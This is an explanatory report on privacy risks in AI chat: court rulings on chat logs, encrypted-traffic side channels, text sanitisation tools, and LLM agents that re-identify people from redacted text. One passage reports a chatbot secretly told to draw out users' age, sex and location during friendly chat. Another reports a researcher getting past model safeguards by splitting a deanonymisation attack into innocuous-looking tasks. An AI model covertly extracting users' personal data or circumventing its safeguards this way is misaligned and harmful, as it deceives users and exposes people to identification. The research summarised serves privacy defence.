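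In March 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs. This number is not directly comparable with the 20 million, because one conversation can contain many outputs. An assistant's reply can be as revealing as the prompt. If the manager had asked for a letter to Maria, the output would have been the letter, with her name and the reason for her reduced hours.

### Legal privilege

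People often ask chat assistants for legal help, and some may assume that the law protects these conversations like those with a lawyer. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, while the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered both in *United States v. Heppner*. After learning that he was under investigation, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on his possible defence. He later sent them to his lawyers. FBI agents seized the reports when they searched his home.

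Rakoff ruled that neither doctrine protected the reports. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to third parties, including the authorities. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested them. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

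A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself in an employment case and had used ChatGPT to prepare it. Her former employer asked to see that material, but the judge refused, treating ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so using it did not amount to revealing her work to an opponent.

The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. Warner represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers who played no part in producing the documents. The decisions also concerned different protections. A litigant usually loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making that likely, whereas attorney-client privilege requires confidentiality from the start. Still, the judges disagreed about how to view typing into a hosted assistant. Rakoff emphasised that another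 company receives the text, and the Michigan judge that the user is operating software. Neither ruling binds other courts, and a manager in Leeds would be subject to English law.

Removing names would not have helped Heppner. The documents were on his own devices, so the investigators knew whose they were. They would still have had the documents if Anthropic had deleted its copies.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

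An outsider can learn something about a conversation without obtaining the text. Assistants usually stream their replies, sending each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. TLS encryption hides the content of these pieces but not their approximate size or the time between them. An internet carrier, a government agency with access to its network, or someone on the same Wi-Fi can record both.

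Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that the sizes of encrypted messages can reveal what a chat assistant wrote. Many assistants sent one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the size of each message revealed the token's length. The researchers trained a language model to guess sentences from these sequences of lengths. It reconstructed 29% of the replies accurately and identified the topic of 55%. Several providers responded by sending tokens in groups or by adding padding, meaningless data that disguises each token's length.

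Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that an eavesdropper could detect a chosen topic even when an assistant sent its tokens in groups. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and sent them all to 28 models. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

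For many models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the software flags. An eavesdropper's guesses could be right much less often than 98% of the time, because real surveillance would involve far more unrelated conversations. If one in 10,000 conversations concerned money laundering, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for every conversation about money laundering.

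McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how the attack would perform at that ratio. For many of the models, they could set the software so that every conversation it flagged was on the topic, and it still caught between 5% and 50% of the conversations on that topic. An agency looking for people who discuss a banned subject could identify some of them this way with few mistakes. However, the result comes from controlled tests on one topic, and the researchers did not report anyone using the method against real users.

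Sanitisation does not stop an eavesdropper from inferring the topic of a conversation. The manager could remove Maria's name, age and city from the request, but the reply would still be about reduced hours during chemotherapy, and an eavesdropper with software trained to detect that topic might recognise it. The eavesdropper would not learn that the letter was about Maria, but could often link the traffic to the clinic's internet connection.

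Providers have to fix this because they control how replies are sent. After Microsoft reported the problem, OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to its streamed replies, and Microsoft did the same on its Azure cloud service. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections. Microsoft said its change weakened the attack enough that it no longer posed a practical risk. In the researchers' tests, random padding, grouping tokens and inserting dummy messages each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Padding and dummy messages also use more bandwidth, and grouping makes the reply appear less smoothly. Users on a network they do not trust can route their traffic through a VPN, which hides it from others on that network, or choose a service that sends the whole reply at once.

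## How text sanitisation works and what it misses

Sanitisation software runs on the user's own device or inside the firm's network. It finds the revealing details in a prompt, replaces them, sends the altered prompt to the hosted assistant and puts the originals back into the reply.

Suppose the manager in Leeds had such a program. A typical one would recognise Maria Kowalska's name and the date, and send this:

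> I run a chain of dental clinics in Leeds with 40 staff. PERSON1, 52, our only orthodontist, starts chemotherapy on DATE1. Draft a letter agreeing her reduced hours.

A table on the manager's device matches PERSON1 to "Maria Kowalska" and DATE1 to "3 March". The assistant writes a letter beginning "Dear PERSON1", and the program puts the name back before the manager reads the letter. The provider never receives the name, but it still learns that a dental chain in Leeds with 40 staff has one orthodontist, who is 52 and about to start chemotherapy.

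Replacing and restoring details can both introduce errors. A program that replaced the age "15" everywhere would also damage the year "2015", so the browser extension in *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces longer details first. The assistant may also alter a placeholder or invent one. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the local table and passes further checks.

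Some programs instead generalise a detail, turning "52" into "in her fifties", or replace it with an invented one, such as "Anna Nowak" for Maria's name. An invented name reads more naturally than a placeholder, but it is riskier if the program fails to restore the real name, because the manager might not notice that a letter is addressed to Anna Nowak but would notice one addressed to PERSON1.

### Four ways to find the details

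The simplest detectors use pattern rules. A rule for payment cards might match 16 digits in a row, and a rule for email addresses might match an @ sign between two strings of characters. Rules are fast and predictable, but they cannot find details with no fixed format, such as surnames.

Named-entity recognition uses a statistical model to label the names of people, organisations and places. Microsoft's free tool Presidio, which researchers often use as a baseline, combines it with pattern rules. Grötzner and Tippe found in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* that Presidio could remove too much and too little. In a question about the Mongol invasions, it masked "Russians" and "Siberians", which made the question unanswerable. It also damaged a line of code by mistaking part of it for a web address, but did not remove the name of a confidential project from the same prompt.

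A token classifier is a model that labels each word or piece of a word, and developers can train one specifically on personal data. It uses the surrounding text, so it can treat "53" as an age in one sentence and a house number in another. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is one such model.

The last option is to have a general language model find the details or rewrite the whole text. Such a model can recognise that "our only orthodontist" refers to one person, which the other methods don't normally attempt. But it is slower and may give different results when it processes the same text twice.

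*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) compares several detectors on English texts. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of personal details that a detector finds). A perfect score is 1.

| Type of text | Presidio | GLiNER, a general entity recogniser | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o, a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
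| Customer support | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Financial documents | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Privacy Filter did best on the first two types of text and GPT-4o on the other three. But GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user who wants to hide a detail from OpenAI cannot use it as the detector. Uppala included it to show what a large model could achieve.

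The medical and legal scores understate Privacy Filter's performance. That dataset labels only details about the person asking the question, so a detector loses precision when it masks someone else's name. Masking Maria's name would count as an error, because the manager wrote the prompt. Recall is more relevant here, and Privacy Filter's was about 82% on the same texts.

Recall also depends on who labelled the data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) tested a version of GLiNER on driving licence numbers and reported recall of 87% under one set of labels and 30% under the dataset's original labels, for the same examples.

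### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter as a free download on 22 April 2026. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser.

The filter looks for eight categories of detail: people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The category for names covers only private individuals, so the filter should leave a public figure's name alone. No category covers a person's age, job, employer or illness. OpenAI (2026) explains in the model card, the technical document that accompanies the release, that the filter often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person. Even if it worked perfectly, the filter would probably leave "our only orthodontist" in the manager's prompt.

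The filter gives each token a score for each of 33 labels. Each of the eight categories of personal detail has four labels, for a token that begins a detail, falls inside it, ends it or is the whole detail. The remaining label marks tokens that are not personal. If "Maria" and "Kowalska" were one token each, the correct labels would be the beginning and end of a person's name.

Choosing the best label for each token separately could produce a beginning without an end, and perhaps mask "Maria" but not "Kowalska". Privacy Filter therefore scores complete sequences of labels, a step known as span decoding. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a series of choices. Leaving out the terms for the start and end of the text, the score of a sequence y is:

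score(y) = Σ s(t, y_t) + Σ b(y_t−1, y_t)

Here, s is the model's score for a label at token t, and b is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. The algorithm excludes impossible moves, such as from "not personal" straight to the end of a name. Users can adjust six settings that affect b. If they penalise long stretches of "not personal", the filter masks more text, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. A hospital might accept the lower precision, while a software firm might prefer fewer false alarms in its code.

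OpenAI reports that its filter achieves 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic test set. Precision rose to 96.8% after the company corrected the dataset's labels. A language model reviewed details that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled, and judged about 10,000 of them to be personal. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. OpenAI tried the same procedure on details the filter had missed, but the model and the reviewers agreed only 85% of the time, so it left those labels unchanged. It also excluded types of personal detail that had no equivalent among the filter's eight categories, so the 98% recall covers only the types the filter was designed to find.

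Uppala measured lower recall than OpenAI's 98%, from 49% on financial documents to 85% on general synthetic text. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because OpenAI counted individual tokens, while Uppala required the filter to mark the exact start and end of each detail. In customer support messages, the filter had an F1 score of 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for people's names.

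Uppala also found F1 scores below 0.04 for names in Persian and Ukrainian. Those texts came from a general dataset rather than one of personal data, and presumably included many public figures, whom the filter should ignore. OpenAI's own tests on synthetic personal data found 86% recall for Arabic and 89% for Russian. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since the languages and texts differ, but a firm with Ukrainian customers should test the filter before relying on it.

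In OpenAI's stress tests, the filter's recall depended heavily on context. Recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the detail, 71% when the phrase came afterwards, and 58% without one. For phone numbers, it dropped from 92% to 32%. This matters for spreadsheets and pasted lists, where a number may have no explanation nearby.

Unusual formatting caused further misses. The filter found 67% of details with digits written as words and 63% of details with odd spacing. Nicknames also caused misses, for example when a user wrote that "marigold" would mean an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the nickname and the detail grew.

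The model card also lists failures on uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and profession-specific identifiers. The filter may miss a new type of password, or mask a harmless string that resembles one. OpenAI advises particular caution with medical, legal, financial and human resources text, and recommends keeping human review for it. This advice applies to the manager's letter, which is both a medical and a human resources document.

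### How misses add up

A filter with 96% recall, close to the 96.5% that OpenAI reports for English, still has many chances to miss an identifier in a long document. If a staff file contains 25 identifiers and the filter catches each one independently with probability 0.96, it has a 36% chance (0.96²⁵) of catching them all, and on average it misses one.

At 98% recall, the filter would completely clear 60% of such files, and at 85% recall, fewer than 2%. It would need about 99.8% recall to completely clear 95% of them.

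Real errors are not independent: a filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. These clustered errors leave more files with no misses than the calculation suggests, but the remaining files contain more misses each. People with unusual names may then bear most of the risk.

One missed name can also undo the other replacements. If the filter replaces "Maria Kowalska" with PERSON1 in the first paragraph but leaves "Mrs Kowalska" in the last, the provider can easily work out who PERSON1 is.

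### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

Even a filter that catches every identifier can leave other clues in the text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see the "left shark thing" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but a reader who remembers the shark costume from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can infer that the writer lived in Glendale, Arizona.

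Staab and colleagues use one language model as a simulated attacker and another as an editor. The attacker tries to infer a fixed list of personal attributes from the text, such as the writer's age or location, and identifies the clues it used. The editor then removes or generalises those clues, and the attacker tries again on the new version. This repeats until the attacker can no longer infer any of the listed attributes, or until a fixed number of rounds is reached.

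Given the manager's prompt, the attacker might report that few people in Leeds fit the description of the orthodontist. The editor could then change "our only orthodontist" to "a member of staff" and "a chain of dental clinics in Leeds" to "a healthcare business".

In tests on Reddit comments, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3% after three rounds. The method protected privacy better than Microsoft's commercial anonymiser and left the text more useful. In a study of 50 people, participants preferred the rewritten versions. But an attacker that still guesses 45% of the attributes correctly is a serious problem for anyone who needs anonymity. A stronger attacker, or one who already knows something about the writer, might do better.

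The user also has to run both models somewhere, and sending the original text to a hosted model for rewriting only changes which provider receives it. Staab and colleagues found that smaller models users could run themselves still beat Microsoft's tool, though not all of them kept improving with each round.

Grötzner and Tippe designed a gateway to rewrite prompts inside a firm's network. It gives a language model written rules based on the GDPR and German trade secret law. The model first removes sensitive details that the task does not need. It then replaces others with consistent made-up details or more general descriptions, deleting these only as a last resort. The goal is a description that fits at least five real people, but the model only estimates this number, since nobody can count everyone who matches a piece of text. The gateway deliberately keeps a fact such as an illness if it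 no longer points to a particular person.

In a test on 127 prompts, the gateway neutralised 89.9% of the trade secrets that only context revealed, compared with 3.1% for Presidio. It removed all the direct identifiers, while Presidio removed 52.6%. On the 27 hardest prompts, the gateway's success rate for personal data fell to 81.6%. All of those failures involved people who had described their careers in detail to get advice. In one case, the human experts could not agree on how many people matched the description.

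These results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model on Google's servers, which stood in for a future local one. Grötzner and Tippe also tried three small models on an ordinary graphics card, but these did not recognise sensitive information from context reliably enough. The gateway averaged 14 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio. The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can find contextual clues, but a firm that copied the tested version would send its unaltered prompts to Google.

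### Encrypting some details and perturbing others

Some details can change without affecting the answer. A translator, for example, can work from a letter with a made-up name in place of the real one. But the answer depends on the value of other details, such as the salary in a question about saving for retirement.

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitiser built around this distinction. It encrypts names, passport numbers and similar details into others of the same format, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. It then decrypts them in the reply with a secret key. This avoids keeping a table of originals, which would itself be a sensitive file, especially at a firm with thousands of users. However, the encryption is deterministic. If a firm keeps the same key, Maria's name will become the same false name each time, and the provider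 could link the prompts about her.

Prϵϵmpt replaces ages, salaries and other numbers whose value matters with nearby numbers, chosen at random under a form of differential privacy. The probability of choosing a number i in place of the true number x is proportional to e^(−ε|x − i|/2), so a smaller ε means more noise. If ε is 1 and the prompt contains no other such number, Maria's age would stay at 52 about a quarter of the time. The ages 51 and 53 would each be 61% as likely as 52, and 42 would be less than 1% as likely. If the prompt contains several numbers, ε is divided among them, so each receives more noise. The program cannot restore these numbers because it does not store the originals.

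Changing related numbers separately can make a prompt inconsistent. A user who gives both a monthly and an annual salary can tell Prϵϵmpt that the annual figure is 12 times the monthly one. The program will then change the monthly salary and calculate the annual salary from it.

The sanitiser had little effect on tasks that did not depend on exact values. Translations of short sentences scored almost the same with and without it. GPT-4 answered all 31 test questions about customer orders correctly when the replacements kept the original values' format. Accuracy fell to 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, such as a postcode with too many digits, and to 71% when they were random strings. Keeping the format therefore seems worthwhile, although the test was small.

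The noise affected calculations more. On questions about companies' financial reports, the median error was 4% at an ε of 1 and 40% at 0.1. At least a quarter of the answers were badly wrong even when no noise was added, so the sanitiser was not the only source of error.

Prϵϵmpt's mathematical guarantee covers only the details that its detector finds. The detector caught 96% of the distinct details in the translation test and 92% of the characters' names in summaries of books and films. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem and exclude facts that emerge from context. In the manager's prompt, Prϵϵmpt could encrypt Maria's name and change her age slightly, but it would leave the mentions of her job and chemotherapy unchanged.

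### Which details the letter needs

The manager can remove much more than a typical filter would, because the letter needs very little of the prompt.

| Detail | Does the letter need it? | What the manager could send |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Kowalska | Only in the finished letter | A placeholder |
| 52 | No | Nothing |
| Only orthodontist | No | "An employee" |
| Dental chain, Leeds, 40 staff | No | Nothing |
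| Chemotherapy | Only in general terms | "Medical treatment" |
| 3 March | Only in the finished letter | A placeholder |
| Reduced hours | Yes | The original words |

A shorter prompt would do the job:

> Draft a letter to PERSON1, an employee, agreeing reduced hours from DATE1 during medical treatment.

After restoration, the letter would probably differ little from one based on the full prompt. Its expression of sympathy might be less specific, but the manager could add a sentence by hand.

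The details the manager needs to include depend on the request. To advertise for a temporary replacement, the manager would have to mention orthodontics and Leeds, but not the illness. To plan working hours around the likely side effects, the manager would have to mention chemotherapy, but not the town. A filter with one fixed list of categories cannot make these distinctions, because it removes the same categories whatever the user asks for.

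*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. The researchers removed one statement at a time and used an automatic scoring model to compare the replies. When users wanted a specific task done, removing information about their relationships lowered the score by an average of 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78. Because the points come from a model and have no natural unit, the direction and relative size of the changes matter more than the exact figures.

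For specific tasks, replacing health information with made-up information scored 14 points lower than removing it, because the assistant based its answer on a false premise. In personal conversations, replacement worked slightly better than removal, since it gave the assistant something to respond to. Liu and colleagues also found that different details can reveal the same information. If a prompt says that someone is a student and spends the day studying, removing only the first statement hides very little.

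Gu and colleagues turned this balance into a formula. PromptGraph divides a prompt into short pieces and gives each a privacy score P, based on how much it reveals. It also gives pairs of pieces a score I for how much each helps a reader make sense of the other. It then looks for the set S of pieces to hide that maximises:

F(S) = Σ P_i − λ Σ I_ij

The first sum covers the hidden pieces, and the second covers every scored pair with at least one hidden piece. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the prompt usable. When Gu and colleagues dropped the second sum, attackers inferred fewer sensitive attributes (24% instead of 35%), but the assistant's accuracy on medical questions fell from 25% to 12%. The small model they used answered few of these questions correctly in the first place.

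When an answer depends on an identifying detail, sanitisation cannot hide that detail without making the answer worse. Grötzner and Tippe's gateway received a request for help with an error code in a program called PhotoMaster Pro X. It changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" but kept the code, which was meaningless without the real name, so the assistant gave only generic advice. In the set of synthetic prompts that included this one, 28% of replies became seriously less useful after the gateway's changes, compared with 16% after Presidio's. A user in this position has to disclose the detail, accept a vaguer answer or use a model that the provider does not control.

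### What users made of such a tool

Rescriber, a browser extension by Zhou and colleagues, highlights possible personal details in a ChatGPT prompt and lets the user replace each one with a placeholder, generalise it or leave it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues left this choice to the user because the user usually knows best which details the task needs.

In interviews, twelve ChatGPT users in the United States tried two versions, one using GPT-4o to find personal details and the other using Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a recent Mac. In a separate test on 240 texts, GPT-4o found 88% of the personal details, Presidio 68% and Llama 63%. However, 94% of Llama's detections were correct, compared with 69% of Presidio's.

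Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's reply in 84% of their attempts. They usually replaced names first, because they considered names sensitive and irrelevant to the task. One participant removed health information and expected a worse answer, but found the new reply very similar. Another rejected a generalisation that changed the meaning by turning "downtown Troy" into "State Park". Several said the highlights drew their attention to details they would not have considered sensitive.

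Participants also noticed that the GPT-4o version sometimes flagged a detail on the second attempt that it had missed on the first, which made one participant doubt the whole tool. They minded missed details much more than false alarms. Some wanted the extension to run on their own device so they wouldn't have to trust another company with the same text.

Participants removed or generalised an average of 8.0 details per successful attempt with GPT-4o and 4.1 with Llama. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. The high ratings for both suggest that users cannot easily tell how much a tool has missed. Zhou and colleagues warn that this could give users a false sense of privacy.

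The sample was skewed towards people who already worried about privacy, and many avoided bringing their most personal prompts to a recorded interview. Even so, several thought hiding one or two details was enough. One participant, who had given both height and weight, felt that changing either would be sufficient.

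## Re-identifying people from sanitised text

A filter that hid Maria Kowalska's name and the date would still leave an age, a job, a city and the size of the business in the manager's prompt. A reader could use these details in two ways. Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person that the text does not state. For example, anyone who knows what orthodontists earn could estimate Maria's income. Re-identification means linking the text to a particular person. Someone could search the staff pages of dental chains in Leeds for one with a single orthodontist, find Maria's name there and link it to the diagnosis in the prompt.

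Both attacks work because combining quasi-identifiers quickly reduces the number of people who fit. Leeds has roughly 800,000 residents. If 1 in 80 is 52, and half of those are women, age and sex leave about 5,000 people. Adding the job leaves a handful at most. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that zip code, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans. An attacker can also use inferred attributes as quasi-identifiers when searching for a name.

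### Inferring what the text leaves out

Early research on language models and privacy mostly studied how models memorise training text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that models can also infer private facts from the text someone gives them. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

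The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand. They recorded each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever they could work these out. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The labels are inferences that the writers had not confirmed, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. But the readers, unlike GPT-4, could see the name of each forum and look up the harder clues online.

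Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that masked the places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool helped most when a comment stated the attribute outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels but by only 14 on those of medium difficulty, where the clue was more likely to be a local phrase or a habit.

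A determined human reader could have made most of these inferences, but GPT-4 made them 240 times as fast and at about a hundredth of the cost. An attacker can now profile thousands of people instead of one.

An assistant could also be designed to draw such details out of its users. The same team secretly instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to learn each user's age, sex and home location while making friendly small talk. It guessed 59.2% of these attributes correctly over 224 conversations. GPT-4 also played the users and was told not to reveal this information, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond. An honest-but-curious provider would not steer conversations in this way.

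### How much information survives

Eight attributes cover only a small part of what a medical record or a long conversation contains. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the whole text an attacker could still infer after sanitisation.

The researchers used two datasets. MedQA contains questions from American medical licensing exams, each with a paragraph describing a patient. WildChat contains donated conversations with a chat assistant, which the researchers summarised first so that the assistant's long replies would not dominate. A language model split each record into single claims, such as a patient's age or one test result.

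The simulated attacker knows three facts about a person and has the sanitised dataset. The researchers drew the three facts at random from the original record and paraphrased them, since an acquaintance would rarely know the exact wording. The attack has two steps:

1. **Linking.** Software searches the sanitised records for the closest match in meaning to each known fact. The record that matches the most facts wins.
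2. **Scoring.** A language model compares the original claims with the linked record, and rates each claim on a three-point scale from fully supported to unsupported.

The researchers convert the ratings to a distance between 0 and 1 and average them over all records. A distance of 0.26 means 74% of the information is still inferable. The table shows the inferable percentage for several methods. For MedQA, it also shows how often a language model answered the exam questions correctly using the sanitised patient descriptions.

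| Method | MedQA: information still inferable | MedQA: correct answers | WildChat: information still inferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitisation | 85% | 69% | 85% |
| Microsoft's commercial removal of identifiers | 74% | 67% | 74% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 47% | 62% | 54% |
| Synthetic records without DP | 48% | 61% | 17% |
| Synthetic records with DP, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 12% |
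| Synthetic records with DP, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 12% |

The 74% is an average share of information, not the share of people the attack identified. The attacker in this experiment already knows who the target is and wants to learn more about them. The linking step, which has a separate success rate, used three random facts to find the right MedQA record 92% of the time in the original text and 79% of the time after Microsoft's tool had processed it.

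The attack scored 85% on unsanitised text and 74% on sanitised text, so removing identifiers lowered the result by only 11 points. But some of the 74% did not come from the sanitised records. Xin and colleagues found that the three known facts alone supported about 20% of the information in MedQA and 35% in WildChat.

The choice of facts also favours the attacker. A random fact from a medical record might be that the patient's lungs sounded normal, which a colleague or neighbour is unlikely to know. When the attacker instead had the first three claims, which often give the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the rate of correct links after sanitisation with Microsoft's tool fell from 79% to 62%. That is still high for information an acquaintance could plausibly have.

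Synthetic data replaces the original records instead of editing them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on the private records and had it write new ones. For MedQA, they prompted it with each exam question and its answer, so the new patient had to fit the question. This kept the records useful but left 48% of the original information inferable. For WildChat, they gave the model no such guidance, and only 17% remained inferable.

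Adding differential privacy to the fine-tuning limited how much any one record could influence the model. This reduced the inferable information in MedQA to 10% or less, but the synthetic records no longer helped the language model answer the exam questions. It answered 42% correctly with records produced at an ε of 1,024, compared with 44% when it saw no patient description. Ratings of the text's coherence fell by 36%. One synthetic patient was in good health with no abnormalities but, a few sentences later, had tenderness throughout the back and limbs. For WildChat, the mix of topics in the synthetic conversations at an ε of 3 was further from the real mix than if every topic had been equally common.

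These results come from one way of fine-tuning one small model, and Xin and colleagues say newer DP methods may do better. An ε of 1,024 is so large that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, so the low leakage at that setting is presumably due more to the garbled text than to the guarantee.

A hospital that wants to share thousands of records could consider synthetic data, but this would not help the manager in Leeds, who has to write a letter about a specific employee.

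### Agents that search for a name

Xin and colleagues gave their attacker three facts about a known person, but an agent with web search can try to identify someone from the sanitised text alone.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The interviewer asked each of the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used these descriptions as quasi-identifiers.

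A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. After checking the top-rated candidates by hand, Li concluded that six of the 24 interviews matched specific published works. Some of these were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors shows only that the interviewee is one of them.

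Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks, which is easy because looking for a paper on a given subject is a normal request.

The interviews contained material that could embarrass people. Some scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, and others described uses of AI that their institutions or journals might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

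Li left a seventh interview out of the count because the paper on the project it described was probably still under review. Once that paper is published, the interview may become easy to match to it. Sanitised text can therefore become less private over time even if nobody changes it, which matters when a provider stores conversations for years.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify people in the same collection. Their agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and they judged nine correct. Neither team could confirm its matches without asking the interviewees.

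Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked the agent to identify the writer. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

A separate experiment tested matching on a larger scale. The attacker starts with a person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's pseudonymous Hacker News account in a fixed pool of candidates. One model summarises every account, and software shortlists the 100 summaries closest in meaning to the profile. A second model picks the likeliest candidate, and a third checks the choice and gives a confidence score. The attacker can require a higher score to make fewer wrong matches, but will then miss more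 people.

With 1,000 candidates, the attack matched 68% of people to the right account (recall), and 90% of the matches it made were correct (precision). Recall fell to 55% with 89,000 candidates. An older method, which matched people on fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, had 0.1% recall on the full pool.

Everyone in this experiment had an account in the pool, which a real attacker could not count on. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

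precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here, π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the attack matches to the right account, and W is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of people without an account in the pool whom the attack still matches to one. Suppose T is 50%, while W and F are both 3%. If everyone has an account in the pool, 94% of matches are correct. If only 1 in 100 people does, precision drops to 14%, because most matches then involve people who are not in the pool.

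A cautious attacker can act only on the most confident matches. In a calculation based on Reddit users, the researchers estimated that such an attacker could keep 90% precision even if only 1 in 10,000 people had a match, and still find about 9% of those who did.

People are also easier to re-identify when more of their text is available. At 90% precision, the researchers linked the accounts of 3% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both of the film forums being compared, and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A long chat history would probably be easier to match than a single prompt.

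### Testing agents on known identities

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a re-identification test with known answers. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and had linked to a public web page. A language model used facts from these pages to write an interview with each person, in the style of Anthropic's interviews. The researchers then checked the interviews for direct identifiers and removed all personal names. Thirty human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones.

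The researchers tried 15 configurations of models and settings, some with web search and some without, and blocked search results from r/IAmA. The best five configurations each named between 47% and 48% of the subjects. The main difficulty was finding the right page, since the agents identified the subject correctly 91% of the time once the subject appeared in a search result.

Three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching, using only what they had learned in training. An attacker could run such a model privately, where no provider could notice or block the attempt.

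The models' confidence ratings also made the attack more practical, because an attacker could discard lower-rated names without checking them by hand. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model had marked as high or very high confidence.

Wen and Li next tested whether masking names would stop the attacks. They used a sample of 143 interviews for which at least one of 12 attack configurations had already identified the right person. After they masked the named entities with Microsoft's Presidio, at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the sample.

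This percentage measures how often masking failed for people whom an agent could already identify, so it does not mean that an agent can name 85% of people, or even 85% of the 822 subjects, from masked text. It also counts a person as identified if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The average success rate of a single configuration fell from 75.1% to 62.0%.

The combined figure of 85.3% may be too low. One of the 12 configurations, Kimi K3, reached exactly that score alone, so the other 11 apparently named nobody it had missed. In another test on the same interviews, the 12 together named clearly more people than the best of them did alone.

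Masking did so little because it changed only 0.42% of the characters. A combination of role, project and dates, written in ordinary words, usually identified people, much as "our only orthodontist" would identify someone at a company with 40 staff.

### From public figures to ordinary users

The subjects of *AgentDoxx* are easier to find than most people because they had all published facts about themselves, and more than 40% were journalists, filmmakers or company heads. Even within this group, the configurations found an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, counting only confident identifications. A professor's publications are indexed and distinctive, whereas an actor shares film credits with a large cast.

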